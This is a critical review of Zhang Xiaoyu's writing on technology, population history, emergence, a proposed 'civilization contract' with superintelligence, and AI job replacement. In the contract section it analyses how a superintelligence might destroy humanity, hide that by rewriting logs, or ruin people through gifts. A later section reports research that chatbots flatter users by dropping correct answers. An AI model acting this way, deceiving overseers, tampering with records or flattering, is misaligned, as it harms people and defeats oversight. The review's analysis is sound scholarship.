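# Reception and criticism of Zhang Xiaoyu's writing on AI and civilization

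## Zhang's histories of civilization and their reception up to early 2025

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar who writes long histories of technology, trade and industry for general readers. He trained in the history of political thought and went to Germany for doctoral study. A question raised in a reading group turned him toward technology. In 2025 he extended his approach to artificial intelligence in *The Pre-history of AI Civilization* (《AI文明史·前史》). In it, he treats AI as a successor civilization and asks how humans might live alongside a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work.

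In *Technology and Civilization* (《技术与文明》, Guangxi Normal University Press), which was in print by early 2023, Zhang presents technology as a driving force of social change. *Trade and Civilization* (《商贸与文明》) gives commerce a similar role in the making of the modern world, and *Industry and Civilization* (《产业与文明》) covers industrial production and the societies that depend on it. *Within the World* (《世界之中》), which the same press published through its Beijing imprint in March 2025, is a history of China arguing that the country was never as cut off from its neighbours as its people tend to think.

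The AI book rests on four concepts. Emergence (涌现) is Zhang's term for a system reaching a higher level when simple rules operate at large scale. The human equivalent (人类当量) measures how many people's mental output an AI can supply, and at what cost. Algorithmic judgment (算法审判) is his idea that algorithms treat people by neutral rules, often more fairly than other people do. The civilization contract (文明契约) is a proposed agreement under which a superintelligence spares humans so that its own successor will spare it. Of the four, emergence is the most relevant to the histories because Zhang also applies it to the past.

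### Praise for the histories

The painter Pang Maokun, president of the Sichuan Fine Arts Institute, wrote one of the warmer reviews of *Technology and Civilization*. In *在技术与文明之间* ("Between technology and civilization"), Pang (2023) recommended the book to readers of the Chongqing Daily. Three years earlier, he had held an exhibition in Shanghai that included a series of works about technology. He admired the book's range. Zhang picks 14 moments from several thousand years and asks how an invention changed society in each, including how the crossbow set off the unification of China, how firearms altered the course of history, and how the machine gun changed the balance of power in the twentieth century. Pang found the answers fresh and illuminating.

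In his column he recommends the book and disputes none of its claims. The column is good evidence that the book reached an educated reader outside the field and gave him useful ideas, but it does little to establish whether the crossbow chapter is right.

The notice of *Within the World* in Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊) is weaker evidence still. It appeared under the name of Duan Jianqiang, a professor of architecture at Inner Mongolia University of Technology, but it reads like publisher's copy. It describes the book as covering five thousand years of greatness, wonder, hesitation and regret, from the legendary kings Yao and Shun to the early Republic. It does clearly state the book's thesis that the Eurasian steppe, the Yunnan-Guizhou plateau, the East China Sea and the lands around the South China Sea linked China to the outside world, and that China will meet the world with more confidence if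 it remembers this. Duan does not compare the book with other histories of China's foreign contacts, so his notice does not show what Zhang added to them.

In his column, Pang also reports Zhang's conclusion that humans, as animals with bodily limits, have to rely on technology to overcome them, but should not grovel before it or become its appendage. That conclusion seems at odds with questions about how a crossbow unified a country. If the weapon did the unifying, it is not obvious what was left for people to decide.

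### Two charges, and the crossbow

Zhang's way of writing history invites two objections, technological determinism and overgeneralization. Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change and that politics, culture and choice matter little. Overgeneralization means drawing a general law from too few cases, or applying one idea to cases that differ in important ways. A history can have either fault without the other, but a book that explains 14 turning points by 14 inventions risks both.

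Possession of the crossbow does not explain Qin's conquest of its six rivals, completed in 221 BC, because the rivals had crossbows too. A speech in the *Zhanguo ce*, the classic collection of Warring States rhetoric, credits the state of Han with the strongest bows and crossbows under heaven, yet Han was the first of the six to fall in Qin's final wars of conquest. There is still a respectable argument that the weapon was important. A farmer can learn to shoot a crossbow far more quickly than a noble can learn to fight from a chariot, so it favors a state that, like Qin, can register its farmers, feed them and march them out in large numbers. But Qin's advantage more likely came from politics, specifically the household registers, collective punishments and ranks for battlefield merit that its minister Shang Yang had introduced more than a century earlier.

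This refutes Zhang if he means that the crossbow explains the empire, but not if he means only that it made a mass army worth having. Two of his more general arguments, about population and emergence, can also be read as making either a modest claim or a grand one.

### The law of population

Zhang holds that the simplest mathematical laws govern society. He illustrates this with the Malthusian trap, in which a dynasty brings peace, the population grows until it exceeds the food supply, and the dynasty falls.

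The English economist Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798. In *Was Malthus right?*, Romola Davenport (2025) separates the two claims that people now usually mean by Malthusianism. One is that populations grow faster than the resources they depend on. The other is that death is the main check on their growth, with famine and war as the extreme cases. Ni Yuping (2024) explains the mechanism in *“大分流”视域下的清代经济发展模式*, a book on the economy of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). With a fixed amount of land, every additional person lowers income per head, until people starve. More land or better farming, such as drained swamps, rice terraces and new crops from the Americas, brings only temporary relief, because the population then grows again.

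Zhang needs a further step because he is explaining why governments fall as well as why peasants go hungry. He also cites a Qing writer for the claim that population can grow 128-fold in three generations.

To grow 128-fold in three generations, a population must multiply by about 5.04 in each generation. Every couple would need, on average, about ten children who survive and become parents themselves. With generations of 25 to 30 years, that is roughly 5.5% to 6.7% growth a year. The Hutterites, the North American religious communities that demographers use as the standard example of very high fertility, grew by about 4% a year in the mid-twentieth century, with modern medicine and plenty of land.

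The Qing writer best known for this kind of reasoning is Hong Liangji (1746–1809), an official whom the Jiaqing emperor banished for blunt criticism and later pardoned. Hong wrote about population in 1793, five years before Malthus. His ideas had no influence at the time, and he owes his modern reputation to an article that the historian Zhang Yinlin published in 1926. A 1935 article called him "the Chinese Malthus". Zhao Liuyang considers the label not very apt in *一位非典型乾嘉士大夫的心境与生涯*, a review of a book on Hong's life.

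Hong's essay does not contain a 128-fold increase. He writes that after a long peace, the population is five times what it was thirty years before, ten times what it was sixty years before, and at least twenty times what it was a century or more before. Three generations are about ninety years, so his figure for that period is around twenty or less. He then gives the example of a man with three sons, ten rooms and a plot of land. With wives and hired help, the household has ten people, and the house is just big enough. When the grandsons and their wives are added, there are more than twenty people, and the house is too small. By the time of the great-great-grandchildren, the family has grown fifty or sixty times over. This increase, the largest in the essay, takes four generations and is less than half of 128.

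Any explanation of where the 128 comes from is a guess. Compounding Hong's fivefold increase over the latest thirty years three times gives 125, which is close, but Hong did not compound it, and his own figures show only a doubling over the previous thirty years. Alternatively, seven doublings give exactly 128. A population that doubled every generation would reach that in about two hundred years, a plausible lifetime for a dynasty, in which case the error is in "three generations". Interviews and translation can also introduce errors. None of these explanations makes the claim correct as it stands.

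Hong's own numbers are also too high, because the census changed what it counted. As Ni points out, imperial censuses used varying standards and served mainly to estimate taxes. Early Qing registers counted taxable units, of which there were something over 20 million around 1700. From 1741 the government tried to count everyone, and by 1790 its total was about 300 million. Much of the apparent increase came from counting people instead of taxable units.

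Historians now have better estimates, and Ni names those of the demographic historian Cao Shuji as the most influential. Cao puts the population at about 160 million around 1680, a little over 310 million in 1776 and about 436 million in 1851. The population did not quite double over the century in which the Qing was at its most peaceful and prosperous. Growing 128-fold from 1680 would have given more than 20 billion people, over twice the number alive today.

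| Source | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's figure | 128-fold | three generations |
| Hong, whole population | at least twentyfold | a century or more |
| Hong, one household | fifty- to sixtyfold | four generations |
| Cao's estimates | just under twofold | about 1680 to 1776 |

The difference between 128-fold and twofold growth matters less for Malthus's argument than for Zhang's. A population that doubles every century will also strain its land eventually, and many historians see real pressure in late Qing China. But Zhang offers the case as proof that *simple mathematics* rules history. At 128-fold growth, nothing a government did could make any difference, because population growth would overwhelm it within a lifetime. If the population only doubles, the government has a century to open land, change taxes, build granaries or start a war, and Malthus's law is only one influence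 among several.

The dates of the dynasties also fit poorly with a Malthusian explanation of their collapse. Qin collapsed some fifteen years after unifying China, and Sui lasted under forty years. Neither lasted long enough for population growth to cause a crisis, and the usual explanations are forced labour, conscription and failed campaigns. The Taiping war, by contrast, began in 1850, when the Qing population was close to its peak, and on Cao's estimates China had some 70 million fewer people in 1880 than in 1851. On the Malthusian explanation, this is when we would most expect a dynasty to fall, but the Qing lasted until 1912.

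Dou Jianchun and Liu Ruiming (2025) also examine what sets the rate of growth in *赋税结构演变、人口增长与“高水平均衡陷阱”*. They start from the pattern that over two thousand years China's total output kept growing while income per head went through a long decline, which they regard as inconsistent with Malthus's predictions. In the textbook version of his theory, income hovers around a floor and population stops growing when income reaches it. Dou and Liu explain the pattern by changes in the tax system. From the Han dynasty onward, successive reforms moved the burden from persons to land, and a land tax, unlike a head tax, does not make each additional child more expensive. Using a model in which families choose how many children to have, they simulate the reforms and argue that the change in taxation helped keep the population growing.

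They call this a hypothesis, and a simulation can show that a mechanism would work without showing that it did. But if they are even partly right, the growth rate in Zhang's law was partly the product of decisions in the finance ministry. The charge of overgeneralization seems to me[sic]

 to hold against the law, though not against the mechanism behind it.

### Emergence, from ants to language models

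Zhang applies the idea of emergence to cells, ant colonies, markets, China's reform era and AI. In his account, simple units follow simple rules, and once there are enough of them, the whole can do things that no single unit could.

Ants fit the idea of emergence best. Each ant responds to chemical trails left by its nestmates, and the colony finds short routes to food even though no ant has a map. Markets fit less well, because traders have plans, can read the rules and can lobby to change them. China's reform era hardly fits. The country already had more than 950 million people in 1978, so the scale was there before the growth. The growth followed a change in the rules, when households gained control over their plots and the government opened special economic zones to foreign investment. Zhang could reply that better rules let China realize the potential of its large population, and some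 of the reforms did begin with villagers acting before Beijing approved. But emergence still doesn't explain who changes the rules and why, which is the more interesting question.

The word has a narrower meaning in AI. The historian Zhao Siyuan (2025), in *人工智能与“历史学家的技艺”* ("Artificial intelligence and the historian's craft"), uses it for gains in reasoning that may appear suddenly when developers train a model on massive data. He presents such abilities only as a possibility, and notes that many scholars still see large models as a continuation of earlier tools.

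A scaling law is a different thing. It is a smooth curve that researchers fit to measurements of a model's average error in predicting text, and in its simplest form it reads

*L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the computing power spent on training, and *a* and *b* are constants. In early measurements at OpenAI in 2020 *b* was about 0.05, so ten times the computing power cut the error by around 11%. Nothing in the curve jumps. Emergence, by contrast, is a claim about particular abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and present in large ones.

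Steady improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in ability when evaluators score only finished tasks. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence came from this kind of scoring. The practical change is real either way, since users care whether the task gets done, but it is not evidence of a universal threshold that ants, economies and neural networks all cross.

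The mechanism also differs. Individual ants get no information about how the whole colony is doing, whereas in training, an algorithm computes the error of the whole model and adjusts every one of its internal numbers to reduce it, toward a target that engineers chose. Zhang fairly describes the link between scaling and emergence as a belief, not proven science, and this limits what he can conclude from it. Such a belief can suggest where to look for similarities, but it can't justify predicting the future of civilization from the behavior of an ant colony.

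### His reply on determinism

Zhang's best answer to the charge of determinism is that the worst outcome follows if people do nothing. A thoroughgoing determinist could not add that condition, because he would think people's actions made no difference. The answer also agrees with the conclusion Pang found in *Technology and Civilization*, so Zhang did not invent it to defend the AI book.

However, the reply doesn't address whether action would prevent the disaster that inaction would cause. Hong Liangji saw this problem in 1793. He listed what a ruler could do about overpopulation: settle new land, lower heavy taxes, restrain luxury and the concentration of estates, and open the granaries in bad years. He believed in choice, but concluded that population growth during a long peace would overwhelm all these measures.

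Malthus turned out to be wrong about the long run. Farm yields rose far more than he could have expected and families began having fewer children, so his law no longer held in the form he gave it. That history helps Zhang answer the charge of determinism, but it weakens his claim that the simplest mathematical laws govern society. For this answer to work for AI, Zhang has to name an action that would change the outcome and explain why it would. He proposes the civilization contract as that action.

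## The civilization contract of 2025 and the objections to it

The Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, published an extract about the civilization contract in August 2025. Signed criticism of the proposal is hard to find. Some of the writing on what a superintelligence might do to its makers bears directly on Zhang's premises, but it isn't about him. Most of the objections below are therefore ones the argument is open to, and they shouldn't be attributed to any published critic.

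### How the contract would work

The form of Zhang's proposal reflects his training in political thought. In the best-known social contract, by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, people accept a ruler partly because they are roughly equal in strength, so that even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth. Hobbes also thought that agreements were only words without force to back them. Humans would have no such force to use against a superintelligence, so Zhang relies on the next superintelligence to enforce the contract.

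In Zhang's argument, people build a first superintelligence, 1.0, which could destroy humanity. But a stronger one, 2.0, may come later, and it will be able to examine the time sequence (时间序列), the record of who created whom and how each treated its predecessor. If 1.0 destroyed its makers, 2.0 will see the crime or, if 1.0 altered the record to hide it, the tampering. Either way, 2.0 will distrust 1.0, which will be as helpless before 2.0 as humans were before 1.0. So 1.0 keeps the contract and spares humans, expecting that 2.0 will then spare it.

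Zhang thinks, with some reason, that this would bind machines better than people. Most people die before later generations can judge them, whereas 1.0 may still be running when 2.0 arrives. Human archives burn and historians argue about motives, but a stronger machine might be able to reconstruct from logs what a weaker one did and why. A superintelligence should also be better than a king at working out consequences several steps ahead. But that same ability would let it notice when a threat is empty. People often keep promises that no longer benefit them, out of shame or habit, and Zhang's argument includes no reason to expect either in 1.0.

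### Strangers and dragons

Zhang must first show that a contract between humans and AI is possible. He rejects two comparisons that suggest it is not.

The "dark forest" comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, civilizations scattered through space cannot tell whether a stranger is peaceful, or whether the stranger believes them to be peaceful, and a weak neighbour may overtake them at any time. The safe course is to hide and to strike first at anyone who doesn't. Zhang answers that humans and AI are not strangers, because developers train AI on human culture.

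The novel derives all this from two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. *Dark Forest Theory* reconstructs the argument in game theory and shows that the axioms are not enough. It adds the structural conditions that the novel relies on and builds a game in which the players lack full information about each other. It works out when silence and pre-emptive attack are equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

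This helps Zhang a little, since even true strangers need not always shoot. But it also shifts attention from who the parties are to their situation, and one part of that situation fits AI better than it fits aliens. A weak neighbour that may suddenly overtake you is a fair description of what AI companies are trying to build. Shared culture doesn't remove that fear, as Qin shared much of its culture with the six states it conquered.

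The other comparison, between a superintelligence and a dragon, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. Zhang gives the same reply, so he evidently takes the dragon to stand for something alien. But Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on AI being unfamiliar with people. Ma Siwei (马四维) sets it out in a Chinese summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Engineers grow a modern AI more than they write it. They choose the chips and the network, feed in text from the internet and repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers, but they don't understand what they have grown. If the result is much cleverer than people and has different motives, it will gather resources, computing power and freedom of action, and push people aside.

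That account already includes human text, so Zhang can't refute it by pointing out that AI learns from human text. He has to show that this learning produces human loyalties as well as knowledge of humans. The knowledge can exist without the loyalties, as it does in a con man who understands his victims very well.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took the opposite position to Zhang's in a September 2026 essay called "An Alien Mind". According to *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, Pachocki describes an intelligence that arises very differently from the human brain, and admits that no laboratory has really solved the problem of monitoring and aligning it. The report's own explanation of training lists books, scientific papers, conversations and code as the nutrients. Zhang and Pachocki could agree on that list and still disagree about the kind of mind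 that training produces.

Pachocki's word "alien" doesn't settle the matter either, because developers also train their models to behave in particular ways. A model that has learned human ideas about gratitude and betrayal has the concepts it needs to understand a contract, but whether it would keep one depends on its incentives.

### When keeping the contract pays

A formula that is not Zhang's makes the condition explicit. If 1.0 cares only about its own interests, it complies only if

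*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that a stronger successor arises outside its control, *q* is the chance that this successor detects the breach and punishes it, *L* is what 1.0 would then lose, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the contract. With invented values of *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 100, the left side comes to 5. Any gain above 5 breaks the contract, even though the possible punishment is twenty times as large.

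*L* has to be the *extra* loss that the breach causes. If 2.0 would dismantle 1.0 anyway to free up its computers, then 1.0 loses nothing more by having destroyed humanity first, and *L* is zero. *L* is also zero if 2.0 would leave 1.0 alone whether or not it had destroyed humanity.

Zhang's argument is strongest if *G* is small. Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving people their planet. Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in 2024 by pointing out that billionaires don't give money to strangers just because the sum is trivial to them. That objection is fair, but the contract is meant to give a superintelligence a reason to spare Earth, and a weak reason may be enough when it would give up so little.

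Resources are only part of *G*, though. People might try to switch 1.0 off or build a rival to it, and removing that danger could be worth far more to it than the sunlight. Destroying humanity would also lower *p*, weakening the threat meant to deter 1.0, because the most likely source of a successor it doesn't control is a group of humans with a data centre. If *p* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the left side of the formula would fall from 5 to 1.

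Zhang needs an action people could take to change the outcome, and the formula suggests two. They could raise *p* by making sure that several independent groups can build advanced AI, and raise *q* by keeping copies of the record where 1.0 can't reach them. Keeping copies looks like an easy precaution, but more independent builders would mean more superintelligences that nobody controls, any of which might break the contract.

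### The successor as judge

In Zhang's story, 2.0 simply appears. But 1.0 would face the same problem with 2.0 that humans faced with 1.0, and would understand it better. It might refuse to build a successor it couldn't be sure of controlling, and stop anyone else from building one. Any successor it was sure of controlling would be obedient, and therefore no use as a judge. The contract depends on a period when 1.0 is strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to decide what comes next. Such a period may well exist, particularly if several laboratories reach superintelligence at about the same time, but it may be short.

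Even if an independent 2.0 arrives and finds the evidence, it still needs a motive to punish 1.0. Punishment won't bring anyone back, and 1.0 may be useful. Zhang relies on distrust as the motive, but trust matters most between parties who can hurt each other, and 2.0 is by assumption much stronger. It is also unclear what 2.0 should infer from the killing. It is some evidence about how 1.0 treats those who stand in its way, but 2.0 would be 1.0's successor, perhaps its creation, and would not be at its mercy. If 2.0 does feel threatened by 1.0, it has good reason to disarm it whether or not 1.0 killed its makers.

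An awkward case from Chinese history is Li Shimin, the second son of the first Tang emperor. In 626 he killed two of his brothers, including the crown prince, and within months his father had given up the throne to him. He later insisted on reading the court's historical records, which emperors were not supposed to do, and historians have long suspected that the surviving account favours him. Later generations knew about both the killings and the interference with the record, yet they remember him as Emperor Taizong, one of China's best rulers. His successors judged him by what he did with power, and a 2.0 might judge the same way.

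The record is also less secure than Zhang assumes. Engineers can make tampering visible by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a change anywhere breaks the chain from that point on. But anyone who holds every copy can hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. Even an intelligence that draws better conclusions from evidence can't recover evidence that no longer exists. An empty planet would be hard to hide, but the cause might be easier to disguise, since 1.0 could blame a war or an epidemic, and it might have chosen the data from which 2.0 learned its history.

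Another objection is the precedent humans have set in how they treat other species. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the total mass of mammals on Earth, humans about 36% and wild mammals about 4%. A machine that searched the time sequence for how stronger species customarily treat weaker ones would find that humans eat some, crowd out most of the rest and protect a few. Zhang could reply that the contract concerns creators, and that other animals did not create humans. That would save the rule but make it look rather tailored to humans, who are proposing it. He could also point to whaling bans and nature reserves, which suggest that the precedent is still changing.

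### Cooperation between generations

The best support for Zhang comes from economics. In a 1975 essay on whether charity is really cooperative egoism, Peter Hammond analysed what economists now call the pension game. Each person has something to spare when young, has nothing when old, and cares about nobody else. Since the old can never repay the young, it seems that the young would let them starve.

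Suppose everyone follows the rule "support your elder, unless your elder refused to support someone who deserved it". A young person who refuses to support a deserving elder will get nothing in old age, because the next generation will apply the rule to her. She will still deserve support if she refuses an elder who broke the rule. Following the rule is in everyone's interest, provided the old gain more from the support than the young give up to provide it. This is very close to the civilization contract, in which 1.0 supports humans so that 2.0 will support 1.0.

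Jacques Crémer extended the idea to organizations in 1986. In his model, workers stay for a limited time and their careers overlap. Those about to leave slack off because nobody can punish them once they are gone, but younger workers keep working because they want their colleagues' cooperation later. Cooperation can therefore last in an organization even if all its members are self-interested. So Zhang is right in his central intuition that a party may have a selfish reason to help those who can never repay it.

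Zhang's case lacks several features of these models. In the models, a new generation always arrives, and the old one can neither prevent it nor design its preferences. Everyone also eventually becomes weak and needs help, whereas 1.0 may never need anything from 2.0 except to be left alone. If 1.0 expected to be shut down whatever it did, it would be in the same position as Crémer's departing workers.

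The chain also must not have a known end. If some final superintelligence knows that nothing stronger can follow, it has no reason to spare its predecessor. The predecessor can foresee this, so it has no reason to behave well either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier system back to 1.0. Uncertainty about where the chain ends can prevent this, but only if the chance of a further successor stays high enough at every link.

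V. Bhaskar showed in 1998 that when each generation can see only a limited stretch of the past, cooperation of this kind breaks down unless people randomize their choices in a rather delicate way. Each generation judges the one before it and is judged by the one after. If 2.0 punishes 1.0, 3.0 has to know why, or it may mistake a just punishment for a crime. 3.0 therefore needs the record of what 1.0 did to humans, and 4.0 may need it too. Zhang is right to emphasize the time sequence, but it has to survive intact for much longer than his story about 1.0 and 2.0 suggests.

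Even when all the conditions hold, the pension game has another equilibrium in which nobody supports anybody, because a young person who expects nothing from the next generation has no reason to give. The theory shows that a contract between generations can sustain itself once everyone expects it to, but not that the first superintelligence, which will have no earlier one's example to follow, will expect it to.

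### The conversation with Claude

Zhang tried the argument out in late 2024 on Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. Claude did not refute it. This was a sensible way to look for objections, but the result is very weak evidence that the contract would work.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found in 2023 that leading assistants, including Claude, often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. An author who presents his own theory to a chatbot over a long conversation invites this kind of agreement.

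The more often Claude also fails to refute bad arguments, the less the result should persuade anyone. If Claude failed to refute 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, someone who gave the contract a 30% chance of being sound should raise that estimate to about 34%. A better test would also give fresh copies of Claude the opposite argument, for instance that 1.0 should destroy humanity because 2.0 will respect only strength. If Claude refuted neither argument, the test would give no reason to favor one over the other.

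A chatbot's concession also does not establish what a superintelligence would do. The Claude of 2024 had no power to destroy humanity and nothing to gain from it. It produced its answers after learning from human writing, including many stories in which machines explain their intentions toward people.

### Ruin by gifts

Zhang raises one of the most serious objections himself. A superintelligence might ruin humans without attacking them, by giving them nuclear fusion, brain interfaces and immortality. People would probably ask for all three, but limitless energy could remove much of the need for human work, brain interfaces could give whoever ran them power over people's judgment, and a population that never died might stop having children.

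In the formula, the gifts lower *q*. When 2.0 examined the time sequence, it would find a record of generosity, with no killing and no tampering. To condemn 1.0, it would have to decide that the gifts were harmful, that 1.0 knew this, and that the humans' consent didn't excuse it. Human courts already struggle with such questions in cases between doctors and patients. 1.0 might also be innocent, having meant well but misjudged what people could cope with.

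The wording of the contract offers little protection, because the stronger party can interpret it. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) propose a different contract with superintelligence in a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, but concede that every line of such a contract might be open to reinterpretation. "Spare humans" could mean keeping people alive or leaving them able to run their own affairs, and the gifts might achieve the first while destroying the second.

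Zhang admits that the contract needs a further mechanism. An obvious candidate is a right to refuse the gifts, or to accept them slowly enough to see their effects. But someone would have to enforce that right against 1.0 while people could still refuse, and 2.0 might not exist in time to do so. If humans could enforce it themselves, they would already have much of the control over 1.0 that the contract was meant to make unnecessary.

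## The forecast that AI will replace 99% of jobs, tested against 2026

Zhang's claim that AI can replace 99% of human jobs is easier to test than the civilization contract, because companies already sell systems that do some of this work, while the contract depends on machines that nobody has built.

No economist, technologist or reviewer appears to have published a reply to this claim that names Zhang. The closest is *AI很快取代大部分工作岗位？*, a post by Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Hu responds to people who had said over holiday dinners that AI would take most jobs within ten to twenty years. He says that this will never happen, and also that "we" will never allow it. The second answer somewhat weakens the first, because nobody would need to stop AI from taking most jobs if it were unable to do so.

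Zhang's 99% figure is a claim about what AI *can* do. That many jobs will disappear only if employers also find AI cheaper, customers and the law accept it, and too little new work appears for people. Employment figures can't refute Zhang's claim, because it is about capability and gives no year, though they could refute a forecast that 99% of jobs will be gone by a particular year.

Yang Haiyan (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI替代人类，还有多长的路要走？*, arguing that technical limits, organizational practices and legal rules all stand between AI and full replacement. Of these, the technical limits are probably weakening fastest. The legal ones may be getting stronger, at least in China. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes a steep two-year rise in fear of AI unemployment among both the public and officials there. In October 2026 the State Council's general office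 issued guidance on the subject. According to Zhu Yonghua (2026), in *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”*, officials reviewing AI projects that might displace many workers must now assess the effect on employment, and labour-intensive industries are to adopt AI cautiously. If officials enforce this, people will keep some jobs that AI could do.

### The human equivalent

Zhang's main economic argument that AI will replace workers is that it costs less. In a January 2026 interview, he estimated that a person produces at most 200,000 tokens a day, at a cost of about 100 yuan (roughly $14). A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. Zhang put the price of a model at about 1 yuan per million tokens. At that price, 200,000 tokens cost 0.2 yuan, so the person costs 500 times as much as the AI.

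The interview credits the term "human equivalent" to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The credit is fair for the underlying idea. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and estimated how many people's thinking future data centres could match. He did this to work out how much automated researchers would speed up AI research. Zhang uses the idea differently, for a comparison with a day's wage.

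Zhang's assumptions favor the human worker. At Aschenbrenner's rate, an eight-hour day comes to 48,000 tokens, less than a quarter of Zhang's figure. Zhang's daily wage of 100 yuan is also low. China's statistics bureau put the average annual wage in urban private companies at 69,476 yuan in 2024, or about 280 yuan per working day. With both changes, AI comes out nearly 6,000 times cheaper per token, which would strengthen Zhang's case if tokens were the right unit.

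But employers pay for finished work. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the employer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and each attempt costs *c* for the model and *v* for a person to check the result. So

cost per accepted task = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

If the task is a day's work, *c* is Zhang's 0.2 yuan, and we use invented values of *v* = 20 and *p* = 0.5, an accepted task costs 40.4 yuan, about 40% of the person's cost. Even if the model were free, the cost would only fall to 40 yuan, because nearly all of it is human checking. The formula also understates the cost of using AI, because it assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a failure costs nothing except another attempt.

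Zhang could fairly reply that people's work needs checking too. If checking a person's day of work also costs 20 yuan and the work is acceptable nine days in ten, the person costs 133 yuan per accepted task, which makes AI 3.3 times cheaper, still far short of 500 times.

He concedes that useful output costs more than raw tokens, which can remove most of the factor of 500. This doesn't defeat his argument, because many employers would switch to something 2.5 times cheaper. In programming, automated tests can do part of the checking, so *v* may fall a long way. His forecast therefore depends on how fast *p* rises and *v* falls, neither of which can be inferred from the price of tokens.

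### What AI could do by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, AI agents working on the company's own research completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The rate varied widely by type of work. The table puts OpenAI's success rates into the formula and keeps the invented checking cost of 20 yuan and the cost of 100 yuan for a person, so only the second column is data.

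| Work given to the agents | Success rate | Cost per accepted task | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 25.6 yuan | 3.9 times cheaper |
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 43.9 yuan | 2.3 times cheaper |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 80.8 yuan | 1.2 times cheaper |

OpenAI's spending is an even better check on the human equivalent. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000. At 1 yuan per million tokens, $2,400 buys about 17 billion tokens, which is a day's output from 85,000 people by Zhang's measure. The best models cost far more than that, but even at a hundred times the price, each researcher would have the equivalent of 850 extra colleagues. OpenAI's research has not sped up nearly that much. Agents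 use many of their tokens to reread files and repeat failed attempts, and the human equivalent counts all of these as work.

The same spending also gives Zhang some support. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a company wouldn't increase its use this quickly if it got nothing in return. So far OpenAI has added AI to its researchers' work without removing them, and Udinmwen quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

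Zhang's best evidence comes from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If that continued through 2027, models would complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. However, METR's tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, where *v* is low. A nurse or a site manager does much less work of that kind.

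### What had happened to jobs

Employment has changed far less than AI has. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). The International Business Times reported the same month that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

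This fits Zhang's expectation that the owners of machines will gain at the expense of workers. But labour's share had been falling slowly for decades before language models existed, and it can fall without anyone losing a job if profits grow faster than pay.

The Chinese evidence points mainly to problems for entry-level workers. Zhu cites a ShanghaiTech University study of several hundred million job advertisements, which found that AI was reorganizing tasks more than it was abolishing occupations. For example, AI now writes basic code for Java engineers, while designing systems and dealing with failures have become more valuable. The jobs under most pressure, in which beginners used to learn, pay 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month and consist largely of document entry and routine communication.

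In *当 AI 越来越聪明*, Yang Yanqing, Chen Haowen and Jiang Rui (2026) use an economic model to study how improvements in AI affect workers. When AI can do only routine production work, it displaces beginners and some mid-level professionals, and wage inequality may widen. Once it can also give expert advice, less experienced workers share in the gains and inequality grows more slowly. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why the job losses of 2026 might not continue steadily until 99% of jobs are gone.

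Youth unemployment is weaker evidence for Zhang's forecast than it looks. Among urban Chinese aged 16 to 24 who are not students, the rate in 2026 has been above 16%. But it was 18.9% in August 2025, when AI was less capable, and the property slump and record numbers of graduates can explain much of it. Peking University also reports preliminary research that found AI had no obvious effect on China's total-factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, although sectors that make AI tools and products did show gains. If AI were already doing most people's work, the national figure should have jumped. That may still happen, since computers also took years to raise productivity.

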